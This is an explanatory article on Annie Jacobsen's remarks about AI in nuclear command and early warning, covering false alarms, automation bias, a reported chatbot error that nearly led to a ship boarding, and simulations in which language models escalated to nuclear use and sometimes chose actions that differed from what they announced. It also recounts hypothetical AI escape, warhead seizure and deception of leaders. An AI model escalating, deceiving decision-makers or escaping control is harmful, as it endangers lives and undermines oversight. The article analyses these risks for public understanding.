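# Annie Jacobsen on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and early warning

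## How does Jacobsen say a nuclear war would begin, and where could AI enter?

Annie Jacobsen is an American investigative journalist who writes about military and intelligence programmes. Her seventh book, *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024), follows an imagined nuclear war from the first missile launch to the end of civilisation, much of it minute by minute. She has spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) only briefly, mostly in conversation, but she has described at length the system that AI would become part of. This system, called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), consists of the people, sensors, computers and radio links that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders to the weapons.

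Jacobsen told Michael Mechanic, in *An interview with Annie Jacobsen, author of 'Nuclear War'* (2024), that the idea came to her during the first Trump administration, when American commanders were talking on television about the dangers of a war with North Korea. Starting during the pandemic, she interviewed more than 40 people, including former defence secretaries, weapons designers and launch officers. She also drew on declassified war plans and war games, and a lieutenant general who had run such scenarios for NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, read the text before publication. Most of her official sources had retired, and the current plans are secret. She took the individual elements of her story from sources but constructed the sequence of events herself.

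### One warning, from satellite to launch

American NC3 consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. A group of infrared satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, would react first. Jacobsen told the podcast 80,000 Hours that these satellites detect the hot exhaust of a long-range missile within about a second of launch. They send their data to ground stations, which work out what has taken off and where it is heading, and to three underground command centres: one beneath the Pentagon, one inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and one in Nebraska that belongs to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the nuclear forces.

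The satellites can follow the missile only while its engine burns, for about five minutes, before it coasts through space. American procedure calls for evidence from two sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, before the warning centres declare an attack real. The military calls this "dual phenomenology". Ground radar can't detect the missile until it rises above the horizon, and Jacobsen puts that second confirmation at about nine minutes after launch.

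By then senior officers are already on the line to the White House. According to a second Congressional Research Service paper, on the authority to launch, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's chief military adviser, would brief the president in an emergency conference. A military aide who is always close by carries the "football", a satchel containing a book of prepared strike plans. The president picks a plan or, if there is time, asks STRATCOM to draw up another. He then proves who he is with codes from a card in his pocket and gives the order, which STRATCOM turns into instructions for missile crews, submarines and bombers. Ballistic missiles can't be recalled after launch, though bombers can still turn back.

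Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and he needs no one's consent. Jacobsen calls this sole authority insane, and she is right that neither Congress nor the military can legally overrule him. In principle, officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

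The book's widely repeated figure of six minutes for the president to decide comes from Ronald Reagan's memoirs, as Jacobsen explained in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Annie Jacobsen*. She accepts that other people have reported other figures. A rough calculation supports her. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes and one from a submarine perhaps half that, and some analysts estimate that detection, briefing and the launch procedure would leave the president less than ten minutes. But unlike the flight times, the six-minute figure is one president's recollection, and no regulation sets it. In her own scenario, it is closer to what the president's advisers would tell him he had than to the time he takes. In the timeline that Tom Collina extracts from the book in *When the World Ends in 72 Minutes* (2024), the president hears of the attack after 3 minutes and 15 seconds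 and orders the counterstrike at 23 minutes, a delay partly caused by his bodyguards repeatedly moving him.

Jacobsen chose the figure of 72 minutes from first launch to the end of the war to suit her narrative. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told her that in an exchange with Russia the world could end within a couple of hours, and she built three acts of 24 minutes each to fit that estimate. The missile flight times are firmer because they come from calculations. She found the time of 26 minutes and 40 seconds for a missile from the Soviet Union to the American east coast in the papers of Herbert York, the Pentagon's first chief scientist, who had commissioned the calculation. Ted Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated for her that a missile from North Korea would take 33 minutes.

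### The scenario

In Jacobsen's scenario, North Korea fires a missile with a one-megaton warhead at Washington, without warning or stated reason. A second missile, from a submarine, destroys a nuclear power plant in California. American interceptors miss. The American president answers with 82 warheads, 50 of them on Minuteman missiles from silos in Wyoming. Jacobsen says that Minuteman missiles can't reach North Korea without crossing Russia, a claim she took from Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists and checked with Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary. Russia's Tundra early-warning satellites can register sunlight or cloud as rocket exhaust and can overcount missiles. In the book, they show hundreds. Washington and Moscow fail to talk in time, the Russian president launches about 1,000 warheads, and the United States fires what it has left.

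In Jacobsen's scenario, the United States answers two North Korean warheads with 82 of its own. John Hyten, another former head of STRATCOM, once said publicly that America would answer one missile with one and two with two. Jacobsen instead relied on other security advisers, who told her the reply would be eighty or so. She points to a planning rule called the "damage limitation requirement", under which the president must prevent further harm by destroying the enemy's remaining weapons before they are launched. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official in charge of a new nuclear strategy review, reportedly wants to give this rule less weight and to have more options for regional nuclear strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). The association thinks the additional options would make nuclear war more likely.

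People make every decision in this story. The North Korean leader chooses to attack, and the American president chooses a large counterattack. A Russian watch officer trusts his satellites, unlike the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who doubted his in 1983. The Russian president then decides not to wait for a telephone call. Computers process the data throughout, and one set of sensors gives badly wrong readings, but none of this requires AI.

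### What the critics dispute

Reviewers have mostly criticised the opening. Michael Ard (2024), a retired CIA officer, reviewed *Nuclear War* for the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He found the book gripping and informative and took seriously its account of weak missile defences, but he did not accept that it had refuted deterrence, the theory that the threat of retaliation prevents attack. He wrote that North Korea's rulers seem more committed to survival than to suicide, and that a surprise strike of this kind would also be an intelligence failure "of the highest magnitude". Responsible Statecraft's *Cartoonish claims about nuclear war scenario are unhelpful* is harsher. It argues that a surprise attack is the least likely way for a nuclear war to start, and that a ruler who lives lavishly while his people starve has every reason to keep things as they are. It prefers the scenario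 in a novel by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, in which a North Korean radar crew mistakes a faulty airliner for a bomber and each government then misreads the other.

Jacobsen answers that she took her madman from Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed the first thermonuclear bomb and who named such a leader as his greatest fear. She adds that her title promises *a* scenario, not the only one. That is fair, but she doesn't make a case for how likely her opening is. For anyone interested in warning systems, the misread airliner is the more instructive beginning, because the error starts with a sensor crew rather than a mad leader.

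Critics also object to the flight over Russia, saying that American planners would use submarines, which could hit North Korea without crossing Russian territory. Collina concedes this but suggests that Jacobsen may have meant to show a bad choice made in a hurry. James Ragland, reviewing *Nuclear War: A Scenario* for the US Air Force's university press, complains that it follows a worst-case path with hardly any room for back channels, allies, legal safeguards or consultation between departments. Jacobsen has some evidence on back channels. By her account, when reports came in early in the Ukraine war that a Russian missile had struck Poland, a NATO member, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could not reach his Russian counterpart for about 24 or 36 hours.

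The most technical dispute is over launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons in response to a detected attack before the incoming warheads land. Jacobsen presents it as settled policy, saying on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the United States "will not wait to absorb a nuclear attack". Peter Huessy, a nuclear weapons analyst, objects that she treats such a launch as automatic when it is not. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* supports his objection. It keeps the capability but states that the country "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy", because its forces are set up to survive a first strike and respond afterwards. No later review has replaced that text. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, Colby told the Senate in March 2026 that there would be no new formal review.

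Jacobsen answered this objection with some impatience, telling 80,000 Hours that "pundits with PhDs" get very upset about the wording, that no policy forbids such a launch, and that William Perry, a former defence secretary, had told her: "Once we know a missile is coming, we prepare to launch. Period." But Perry's sentence is about preparing, and a president can prepare and still wait. As Collina noticed, the president in her book doesn't launch on warning in the strict sense either, because he gives the order only after California has been hit. The critics are therefore right about the wording, since launch on warning is an option.

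Her stronger point is that the military could push the president to give an order quickly. Military planners call this "jamming the president", and they have a motive to do it, since an incoming strike could destroy the silo missiles on the ground. The Pentagon promises time for full deliberation only in "the most plausible scenarios", which presumably don't include a surprise attack on Washington.

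### Where AI could enter

Someone could add AI at six points in the same warning sequence. These points follow from the sequence, but Jacobsen did not list them herself.

1. Sensing. Software could judge whether an infrared flash is rocket exhaust or sunlight on cloud, the confusion she attributes to the Russian satellites.
2. Fusing data. Software could merge satellite and radar reports into a single verdict on whether an attack is under way. If one model interpreted both, a single fault could corrupt two sources that are supposed to check each other.
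3. Advising leaders. A large language model, an AI system trained on text that produces text, could condense the warning for the president, guess at the enemy's intentions or recommend a reply.
4. Planning strikes. At present the president gets a plan from outside the prepared book only if time permits. AI might produce one in minutes, and might also point out that the chosen missiles will cross Russia.
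5. Sending orders. Software could route a launch order around damaged links, or check that the order is genuine.
6. Authorising launch. A machine could give the order itself, or release weapons once certain conditions were met.

The last of these, authorising a launch, differs in kind from the others, and people already separate it from advising. At his Senate confirmation hearing to head STRATCOM, Hyten said that his job would be to advise and that the authority to order a launch lay with the president. Mark Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. If an adviser, human or machine, is wrong, somebody else still has to act before a missile is launched, but nobody further along can stop a mistake by whoever authorises the launch.

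American plans, so far as officials have described them, give AI an advisory role. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthony Cotton said as head of STRATCOM that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. With a human in the loop, a machine cannot complete a given action until a person approves it.

How much protection that gives depends on what the person can do with the advice, and Jacobsen's interviews are more informative about this than her scenario. Panetta told her that presidents almost do not want to know about nuclear war plans. Postol, who knows something of what the book of strike options contains, told her that it simplifies the choices so much that a president might hardly understand what he was authorising. The president would have sole legal authority to launch, but nearly everything he knew about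 the attack would have come from other people and their software in the previous few minutes.

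## What has Jacobsen said about AI and nuclear weapons?

Jacobsen has said little about AI in nuclear command. Most of her comments date from 2024, when she was promoting the book, and the interviewer usually raised the subject. Her longest discussion takes up about ten minutes of a podcast more than two hours long.

The earliest of these remarks is about hacking rather than AI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, Fridman asked Jacobsen whether a cyberattack could feed false signals into the launch procedure or shut down its communications. She said she had put such questions to General Touhill, the US government's first cyber chief. She answered that nuclear command and control "and really the triad" (the land-based missiles, submarines and bombers) run on analog systems, and that nobody can hack into a system that has no digital interface. She then turned to what her book does cover,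 the breakdown of communications after a bomb has gone off. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Annie Jacobsen on Nuclear War* spent about six minutes on cyberattacks and then moved to the concentration of power. Its published outline has no heading for AI.

### An origin story

Her fullest remarks come from The Diary of CEO's episode *Nuclear War Expert* (13 May 2024), whose machine-made transcript doesn't mark who is speaking. The host, Steven Bartlett, said that people from Google and DeepMind had described to him a future in which elected leaders are AIs or work in lockstep with them. He asked whether Joe Biden or a very advanced AI would be better placed to decide on a nuclear launch.

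Jacobsen did not choose, and instead offered an "origin story" from *The Pentagon's Brain* (2015), her history of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. During the Second World War, she said, a "computer" was a person who worked out trajectories with a pencil. After the war, the mathematician John von Neumann persuaded the Atomic Energy Commission to pay for a machine that could think for itself, which he built at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. At first he could beat the machine at arithmetic, but one day, in 1946 or 1947 as she remembers it, the machine beat him, and he realised that computers had become "smarter than me, than man". The Defense Department later hired J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, to make computers smaller and easier to work with. In 1983, she said, DARPA announced its first robotic AI programme, saying that "the battlefield is no place for humans".

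The outline is right, but some of the details are wrong. Von Neumann's Princeton machine did not run until 1951, so he must have lost that contest later or to another computer. One of the machine's first large jobs was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, which is better evidence than the anecdote for her point that computing and nuclear weapons developed together. DARPA did begin a big AI programme, Strategic Computing, in 1983, but it had already paid for a mobile robot, Shakey, in the 1960s. Only one of the three applications it planned in 1983, a driverless vehicle, removed the human operator. The other two, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle, would now count as decision support, which is software that gathers or interprets information for a person who then decides.

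Jacobsen told 80,000 Hours another story about Licklider. She said that during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy became alarmed at how long it would take to dial Khrushchev on a rotary telephone and turned to Licklider for something faster, which led to the internet. This is hard to accept as told, because Washington and Moscow did not set up their hotline until 1963, after the crisis, and it was a teleprinter link. Licklider's 1960 paper, *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed that people should set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work in between. This early argument for keeping people in charge of machines would have been useful to Jacobsen when Bartlett asked who should decide, but she didn't use it, even though Licklider features in her own history.

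### The chatbot's story and the analog missile

Bartlett then said that he had asked ChatGPT to imagine how the world might end. In its story, an AI escaped from its computer and, three or four steps in, took control of some nuclear warheads and fired them. He found this plausible. Jacobsen objected that ChatGPT had probably got a lot of its information from the *Terminator* film. She was right to be unimpressed, because people have written a great many stories about machines seizing missiles, and a large language model trained on them can easily produce another. Such a story isn't evidence for or against the existence of a route to the warheads. However, a model advising a commander would have learned from much the same material.

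Her second reason was technical. She said the links between NC3 and the weapons are so secret that she has no access to them. She was much more careful here than two months earlier, when she told Fridman that the whole command system was analog. But she had learned one detail that "stands as an analogy, at least for me". She said American ballistic missiles are very analog because of the fear that Bartlett and his chatbot had described, and that a missile launched from a submarine finds its target mainly by star sightings taken through a small panel that opens in its side. She said the missiles would "probably not" stay analog forever, but that they were analog now, "from what I understand".

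Jacobsen was wrong to call star sighting the Trident missile's primary means of navigation. The missile relies mainly on gyroscopes and accelerometers, which track its motion throughout the flight, and the star sighting is a correction to that system. It is needed because the submarine's position and heading are known only approximately, and a small error at launch becomes a large one thousands of kilometres away. Once the missile is above most of the atmosphere, a sensor measures the direction of a chosen star, and the guidance computer compares this with the expected direction and adjusts the course. The guidance computer is digital, as was the one in the first Minuteman missiles, which the Air Force deployed in 1962.

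She also has the motive wrong. The Navy introduced star sighting with the first Trident missile in 1979 because it wanted better accuracy from a moving launch platform. Star sighting does have a security benefit, since the missile needs no outside signal, such as GPS, that an enemy could jam or fake. But that protects a missile in flight and would not stop somebody from launching it on a false order.

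In these interviews, "analog" often seems to mean old and unconnected. The word is accurate for the president's code card, which Jacobsen told 80,000 Hours works in an "old school analogue way", by call and response, with no biometric scanner. Elsewhere it is misleading. The best-known outdated system in American nuclear command was a digital messaging system. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that it ran on a 1970s IBM computer and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage in 2019, five years before Jacobsen gave these interviews.

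An old system of this kind is protected mostly by its isolation, which can fail. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control computers had no connection to the internet. Jacobsen is right that nobody can hack a system without a digital interface, but American NC3 has had computers in it for decades. The 1979 false alarm she often recounts, in which a training tape looked like a Soviet attack, could not have happened without computers.

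Modernisation is replacing old hardware that few people understood with software that engineers will update for decades. The Sentinel missile, which is to replace Minuteman, comes with new launch centres and command links. The Space Force is buying a new generation of infrared warning satellites. In April 2024, less than three weeks before the Bartlett episode appeared, the Air Force hired the Sierra Nevada Corporation to build the successor to the airborne command post that Jacobsen calls the doomsday plane. None of these purchases puts an AI in charge, but planners now discuss AI and the renewal of NC3 together, as Hays (2026) does in *On the Precipice* for the Federation of American Scientists. Jacobsen's guess that the missiles won't stay analog was therefore more accurate than her description of how they work today.

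### Fooling a leader

The analog question would matter much less if, as Bartlett suggested next, an AI far more intelligent than people might easily break into another country's systems, such as North Korea's. It could show that country's leaders a simulated attack, like the one the Americans saw from the training tape, and trick them into believing that missiles were on their way. Jacobsen agreed at once. She said this would be a very good reason to have no nuclear weapons, or for "everybody" to get ten, a number she admitted she was making up. She thought the world's 12,500 warheads were better than the 70,000 of the 1980s, but still far too many if an AI could trigger their use.

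This is the most serious AI danger in any of her interviews, although it was Bartlett who described it. The AI never has to touch a missile. It only has to corrupt what the people in charge believe, and their missiles would then fly perfectly well on a mistaken order, whether the guidance is analog or digital. The scenario also fits her wider argument, because a leader with a few minutes to decide has little chance to discover the trick. (That last link is an inference from what she says about time pressure. She did not make it herself.)

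Her remedy fits the danger less well. If nobody had nuclear weapons, no AI could trick anyone into using them. Cutting arsenals without eliminating them limits the damage a deceived leader could do but does not make him harder to deceive. It might even lead him to fire sooner, because a leader who has ten missiles in known places and believes an attack is about to destroy them has more reason to fire quickly than one with hundreds hidden at sea. How a small arsenal is based matters at least as much as its size, and Jacobsen did not go into that.

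### Has she argued for a human in the loop?

Jacobsen has said hardly anything about AI and nuclear weapons. In these interviews she does not say that a person must approve every launch, that AI should stay out of early warning, or that software should only advise. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who used to run the Pentagon's joint AI centre, does take an explicit position. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that launch decisions "should remain the sole domain of human leaders". Jacobsen may well agree, but she hasn't said so.

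Jacobsen again passed up a chance to discuss AI in July 2024, on episode *#2174* of The Joe Rogan Experience. Rogan wondered whether AI might be "our way out", since a government without greed or narcissism might be fairer than any human one. Jacobsen neither agreed nor disagreed, but asked whether there was a president he had ever admired. She had come closer to discussing the AI industry earlier in the conversation, when she said that Silicon Valley firms that can build weapons faster and cheaper are threatening the old defence contractors. She feared that the competition would lead to more weapons "under the guise of defense". Her concern was procurement, and she did not discuss who would control the weapons.

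Jacobsen does describe how people behave inside the system, and her account gives reasons both to trust and to doubt human judgment. "Speed is not conducive to wisdom," she told Fridman, about advisers pressing a president for a quick counterattack. She told 80,000 Hours that in every false alarm on record there was "a last-minute save", which she considers very dangerous to depend on. In the case she knows best, an officer who had found the mistake telephoned to report it. An advocate of human control could use both remarks, because machines make the process faster and people have so far caught the errors.

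But she has also collected evidence that people would be a weak safeguard. She asked Glen McDuff, a weapons engineer and historian at Los Alamos, whether the head of STRATCOM might defy a launch order. "You have a better chance winning Powerball," he told her. Jacobsen added only that a commander might hesitate if he thought the president was behaving unreliably. When Fridman said that he would refuse the order himself, she replied that nobody becomes the head of STRATCOM without being someone who follows orders.

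The same disagreement came up a year later in *Annie Jacobsen on Nuclear War, Intelligence Operations, and Conspiracy Realities* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. The economist Tyler Cowen asked how likely the United States would be to fire everything back if Russia or China launched a full attack by mistake. Jacobsen said it was certain, citing her interviews with people who once had the power to make it happen. Cowen put the likelihood at 60 or 70 per cent. He said that people tell an interviewer they would do their job, and that nobody really knows what goes on in a president's mind.

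If Jacobsen is right that retaliation is certain, the president's approval is close to a formality, and a human in the loop adds little more than a few minutes' delay. If Cowen is right, there is perhaps one chance in three that a person would hold back where an automatic system would have fired, and that chance is most of the reason to keep a human in the loop. Jacobsen's certainty makes her book more frightening, but it weakens the case for human control that readers might expect her to make. Neither has good evidence, since no president has faced the choice. But Cowen's doubt about what officials say in interviews seems reasonable, and Jacobsen's own false-alarm stories include people who waited.

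### Fewer weapons, and Cowen's reply

In a conversation recorded on 19 May 2025, Cowen asked Jacobsen whom she would want advising a president during the six minutes. "I don't want anyone to have to make a decision in six minutes," she answered. Cowen replied that the system won't be gone tomorrow, so somebody has to give the advice, and presumably she wouldn't want it to be Kanye West. She laughed but kept to her answer, saying that "no human should have that power or have to make that decision". She meant that the decision should not arise, not that a machine should make it. She went on to say that moving toward disarmament makes everyone safer and a six-minute crisis less likely.

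The position is consistent, but someone who objects to the whole arrangement has no particular reason to say which parts of it should stay human. That leaves a gap, because governments are deciding now what software may do in warning centres and command posts, and disarmament, if it comes, will take decades.

Cowen began his defence of deterrence by arguing that disarming could make war more likely, because a country might lose its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, in the process. He was glad that Israel now had that capability. Jacobsen answered "Yes, yes and no, no", asked whether he thought more weapons made people safe, and never returned to the objection. It was the strongest one he made, and it applies directly to the world of ten warheads each that she had described to Bartlett.

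Cowen also argued that the world had the Second World War without nuclear weapons to deter it, and has had relative peace since. He answered Jacobsen's repeated use of the word "madness" by saying that nuclear deterrence "might be the better insanity of the ones available to us". They also disagreed about Thomas Schelling, the game theorist who had taught Cowen. Jacobsen quoted a 1986 radio interview in which Schelling said that nuclear war could not involve rational men. She thought he had changed his mind in old age, while Cowen took the remark as dark humour from someone who favoured keeping the weapons.

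Her best evidence was Ronald Reagan, who came to office as a hawk. After watching the television film *The Day After*, he wrote in his journal that it had left him greatly depressed, and he went on to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. The world's stock of warheads has since fallen by more than four-fifths. Cowen pointed out that Reagan had built up American forces first, and that 12,000 warheads are still enough to cause everything her book describes. "I don't really feel safer now," he said. She conceded that countries needn't eliminate all their warheads.

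AI came up once, when Cowen said that without nuclear weapons, countries would deter one another with something else, such as biological weapons or "AI as a kind of weapon". He added that the world has had since 1945 to learn how to live with nuclear weapons. Jacobsen answered that biological weapons were a "different lane" and did not respond to the mention of AI. She could have used it to challenge his argument, because the experience since 1945 comes from a system in which people read the warnings and gave the advice, and it is a poorer guide to one in which software does more of both.

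By 2026 Jacobsen had herself turned to biological weapons, the subject of her book *Biological War*. Her remarks on AI that year centre on them and have little to do with nuclear command. In July she returned to Rogan's programme. According to Shortform's *#2534*, a summary of the episode, she stressed that biological weapons need so little equipment and expertise that groups other than governments could make them. If so, Cowen's preference for nuclear weapons over biological ones looks stronger, because a state whose missiles a satellite can trace is much easier to deter than a small group that nobody has identified.

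## Would AI make false alarms and rapid escalation more likely?

AI could make false alarms rarer and still make an accidental war more likely, because the risk depends on how often warnings are wrong and how readily people act on them. Jacobsen draws on two false alarms, one American and one Soviet, in which the machines failed at different points.

### The training tape and the sunlit clouds

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command centre in Cheyenne Mountain and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Somebody had loaded a training exercise into a computer that fed the live warning system. The sensors were working properly, so NORAD's officers could check the raw satellite and radar data. They found no missiles and declared the alarm false within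 about six minutes. William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research, learned of it when the watch officer phoned him during the night. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate site.

The Soviet error was harder to catch. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, received a satellite warning of one American missile, then four more. The satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that rocket exhaust would stand out against dark space. That night the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like exhaust. Radar could not yet confirm or contradict the report.

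Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, described Petrov's reasoning in a debate at the Washington think tank CSIS (*PONI Live Debate*, 2025). Petrov asked himself why the United States would begin a surprise attack with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and new systems often break. He told his superiors that it was malfunctioning. Scharre said an AI in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was trained to do".

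The story partly supports Scharre. An engineer could have written both of Petrov's reasons into the software, but only if someone had thought of them in advance. Petrov didn't need that preparation, which is a real advantage in a situation nobody has planned for. But treating "only five" missiles as a sign of a false alarm is a poor general rule. The war in Jacobsen's book starts with a single missile, and an officer who reasoned as Petrov did might have dismissed it. Petrov later said he had been only about half sure, and that it was lucky he was on duty rather than one of his colleagues, whose training was purely military. His case shows that a person can catch a machine's error, but not how often people would. He also couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors would have had to believe the warning too, while their radars showed nothing.

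In 1979, by contrast, the officers mostly compared one source of data with another, which software can do as well as people, and faster.

### How much an alarm is worth

Real attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. The numbers that follow are an illustration, not estimates. Suppose the chance that an attack begins on a given day is one in a million, the system detects 99% of attacks, and a serious false alarm comes once in 1,000 days. A million days is about 2,700 years. In that time there would be about one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be real about 0.1% of the time:

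0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001

If AI removed nine out of ten false alarms, 100 would remain. Only about 1% of alarms would be real, so an officer who disbelieved every alarm would still be right about 99% of the time.

People may come to trust the better system more than it deserves. If leaders acted on one in 1,000 of the old system's false alarms, they would start one war by mistake in the million days. If they acted on one in 20 of the new system's 100 false alarms, they would start five.

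The answer also depends heavily on the political situation. If the chance of an attack rose to one in 1,000 per day during a severe crisis, about half of the original system's alarms would be real, and doubting an alarm as Petrov did would be much riskier.

A second sensor helps more than the tenfold filter does. Suppose that, on an ordinary day, radar confirms 99% of real attacks and one in 1,000 false satellite alarms. An alarm from both would be real about half the time, compared with 0.1% for the satellites alone. This is why the United States has a two-source rule, called dual phenomenology. But if the same faulty software interpreted both sensors' data, and radar confirmed one in ten false satellite alarms, the figure would fall to about 1%.

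### How AI could make errors worse

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Scharre's example is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 while its operators, who were nominally in control, did not understand what the automation was doing. The Patriot didn't use modern machine learning, but the bias doesn't depend on the kind of software. Shanahan expects it to be strongest in a crisis, when time is short, the evidence is ambiguous and everyone is under extreme stress. He adds that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading, and so have no particular reason to check it.

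Machine-learning systems are also least dependable on events unlike their training data. Scharre pointed out that nobody has training data for a nuclear war, and worried that a system could seem reliable for years of peace and then fail in the first real crisis. This is less of a problem for detecting launches than for interpreting them. Infrared satellites have recorded the exhaust from thousands of missile tests and space launches, but there are no examples of a nuclear attack on the United States from which a model could learn whether a given launch is the start of one. Scharre's January 2025 statement that AI cannot respond flexibly to novelty is too strong for today's models, but nobody can measure an error rate for an event that has never happened.

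An enemy could cause the error on purpose by imitating the signals a sensor looks for, or by poisoning the training data so that a model misbehaves only when a chosen pattern appears. Shanahan also fears faked audio or video of political and military leaders. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on cyber policy, warns that an adversary could use AI to attack command systems and to target decision-makers with disinformation (Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). Jacobsen agreed that such deception was a danger when Bartlett imagined an AI tricking North Korea.

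AI can also change how much time each government thinks it has, even though missiles take as long to arrive as they ever did. If one side's software can find targets and prepare a strike in minutes, the other side has to plan for less warning. It may raise its alert level or buy similar software, which gives the first side the same reason to hurry. Shanahan is especially concerned about AI that could track submarines and mobile launchers, because a country that expects to lose those weapons has more reason to use them early. Removing people from the process would be even faster, and *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda, 2026) discusses why a state might want to threaten to do so. So far, the worry about speed is based on reasoning about incentives, not on any observed crisis between nuclear powers.

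### The Chinese ship

The best recent evidence on automation bias comes from outside NC3. Lillis and Cohen revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026) that an American intelligence report that spring, during the war with Iran, had wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

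An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air.

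According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), unnamed officials caught the mistake only shortly before the planned operation, when they looked closely at the report and found that a chatbot had identified the cargo. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding.

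The episode involved no early-warning sensor or launch procedure, so it doesn't show how often NC3 would fail. It does fit Shanahan's warning, published a year earlier, that chatbots outside nuclear command could distort the assessments that nuclear decisions rely on. He wanted a rule that analysts disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear planning. Such a rule, applied more widely, might have prompted an earlier check here, where the officers trusted the report as a familiar kind of document and didn't know a machine was involved.

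Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that all this happened under direct human supervision, starting with the first question put to the chatbot. The first person involved passed the error on. Others stopped it because a ship moves slowly enough to leave time to ask where the information came from. A president with six minutes to decide might not have time to ask.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

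If chatbots do end up advising leaders, the kind of advice they give under pressure will matter. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, with nothing to show the opponent that this was unintended.

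At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Models threatened strategic strikes, against the enemy's homeland, in 76%. (The 95% in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is a different result, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or alerts.) Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice, from choices that were already extreme. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side.

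GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is the most relevant result for NC3 because decisions about missile warnings also have a deadline. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have thought the model cautious.

These results don't show that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory at the other's expense, so conceding was close to a losing move. Payne also tied each deadline to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. No people played the same games, so the 95% has no human baseline, though Payne cites earlier work in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China scenario.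 He acknowledges that 21 games are few and that newer models may behave differently.

Leaders and advisers also have different jobs. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that militaries already use chatbots to advise human strategists. The deadline result is enough reason to test any such adviser under realistic time pressure before relying on it.

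### The case for using AI

Scharre's opponent in the CSIS debate was Sarah Mineiro, a defence and space consultant. She argued that AI is suitable for nearly all of NC3 except releasing weapons without human oversight, though she admitted to exaggerating a little for the debate. She said that AI already helps to process signals from missile-warning sensors, and that machines are better than people at spotting patterns and deviations from them. If they identify a missile and work out its path faster, she argued, the president has more of the remaining 25 to 30 minutes to think.

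The two historical alarms strengthen her case. Telling sunlight on clouds from rocket exhaust is a pattern-recognition problem, and a model trained on enough examples of both might have spared Petrov his decision. Software that constantly compared the warning screens with the raw sensor data could have shown within seconds that the other alarm came from a training tape. In Jacobsen's book, the Russian system mistakes clouds for missiles, and correcting that flaw would make Americans safer too. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) also sees room for AI to improve how warning systems process and verify information, and Shanahan accepts that better early warning could be stabilising.

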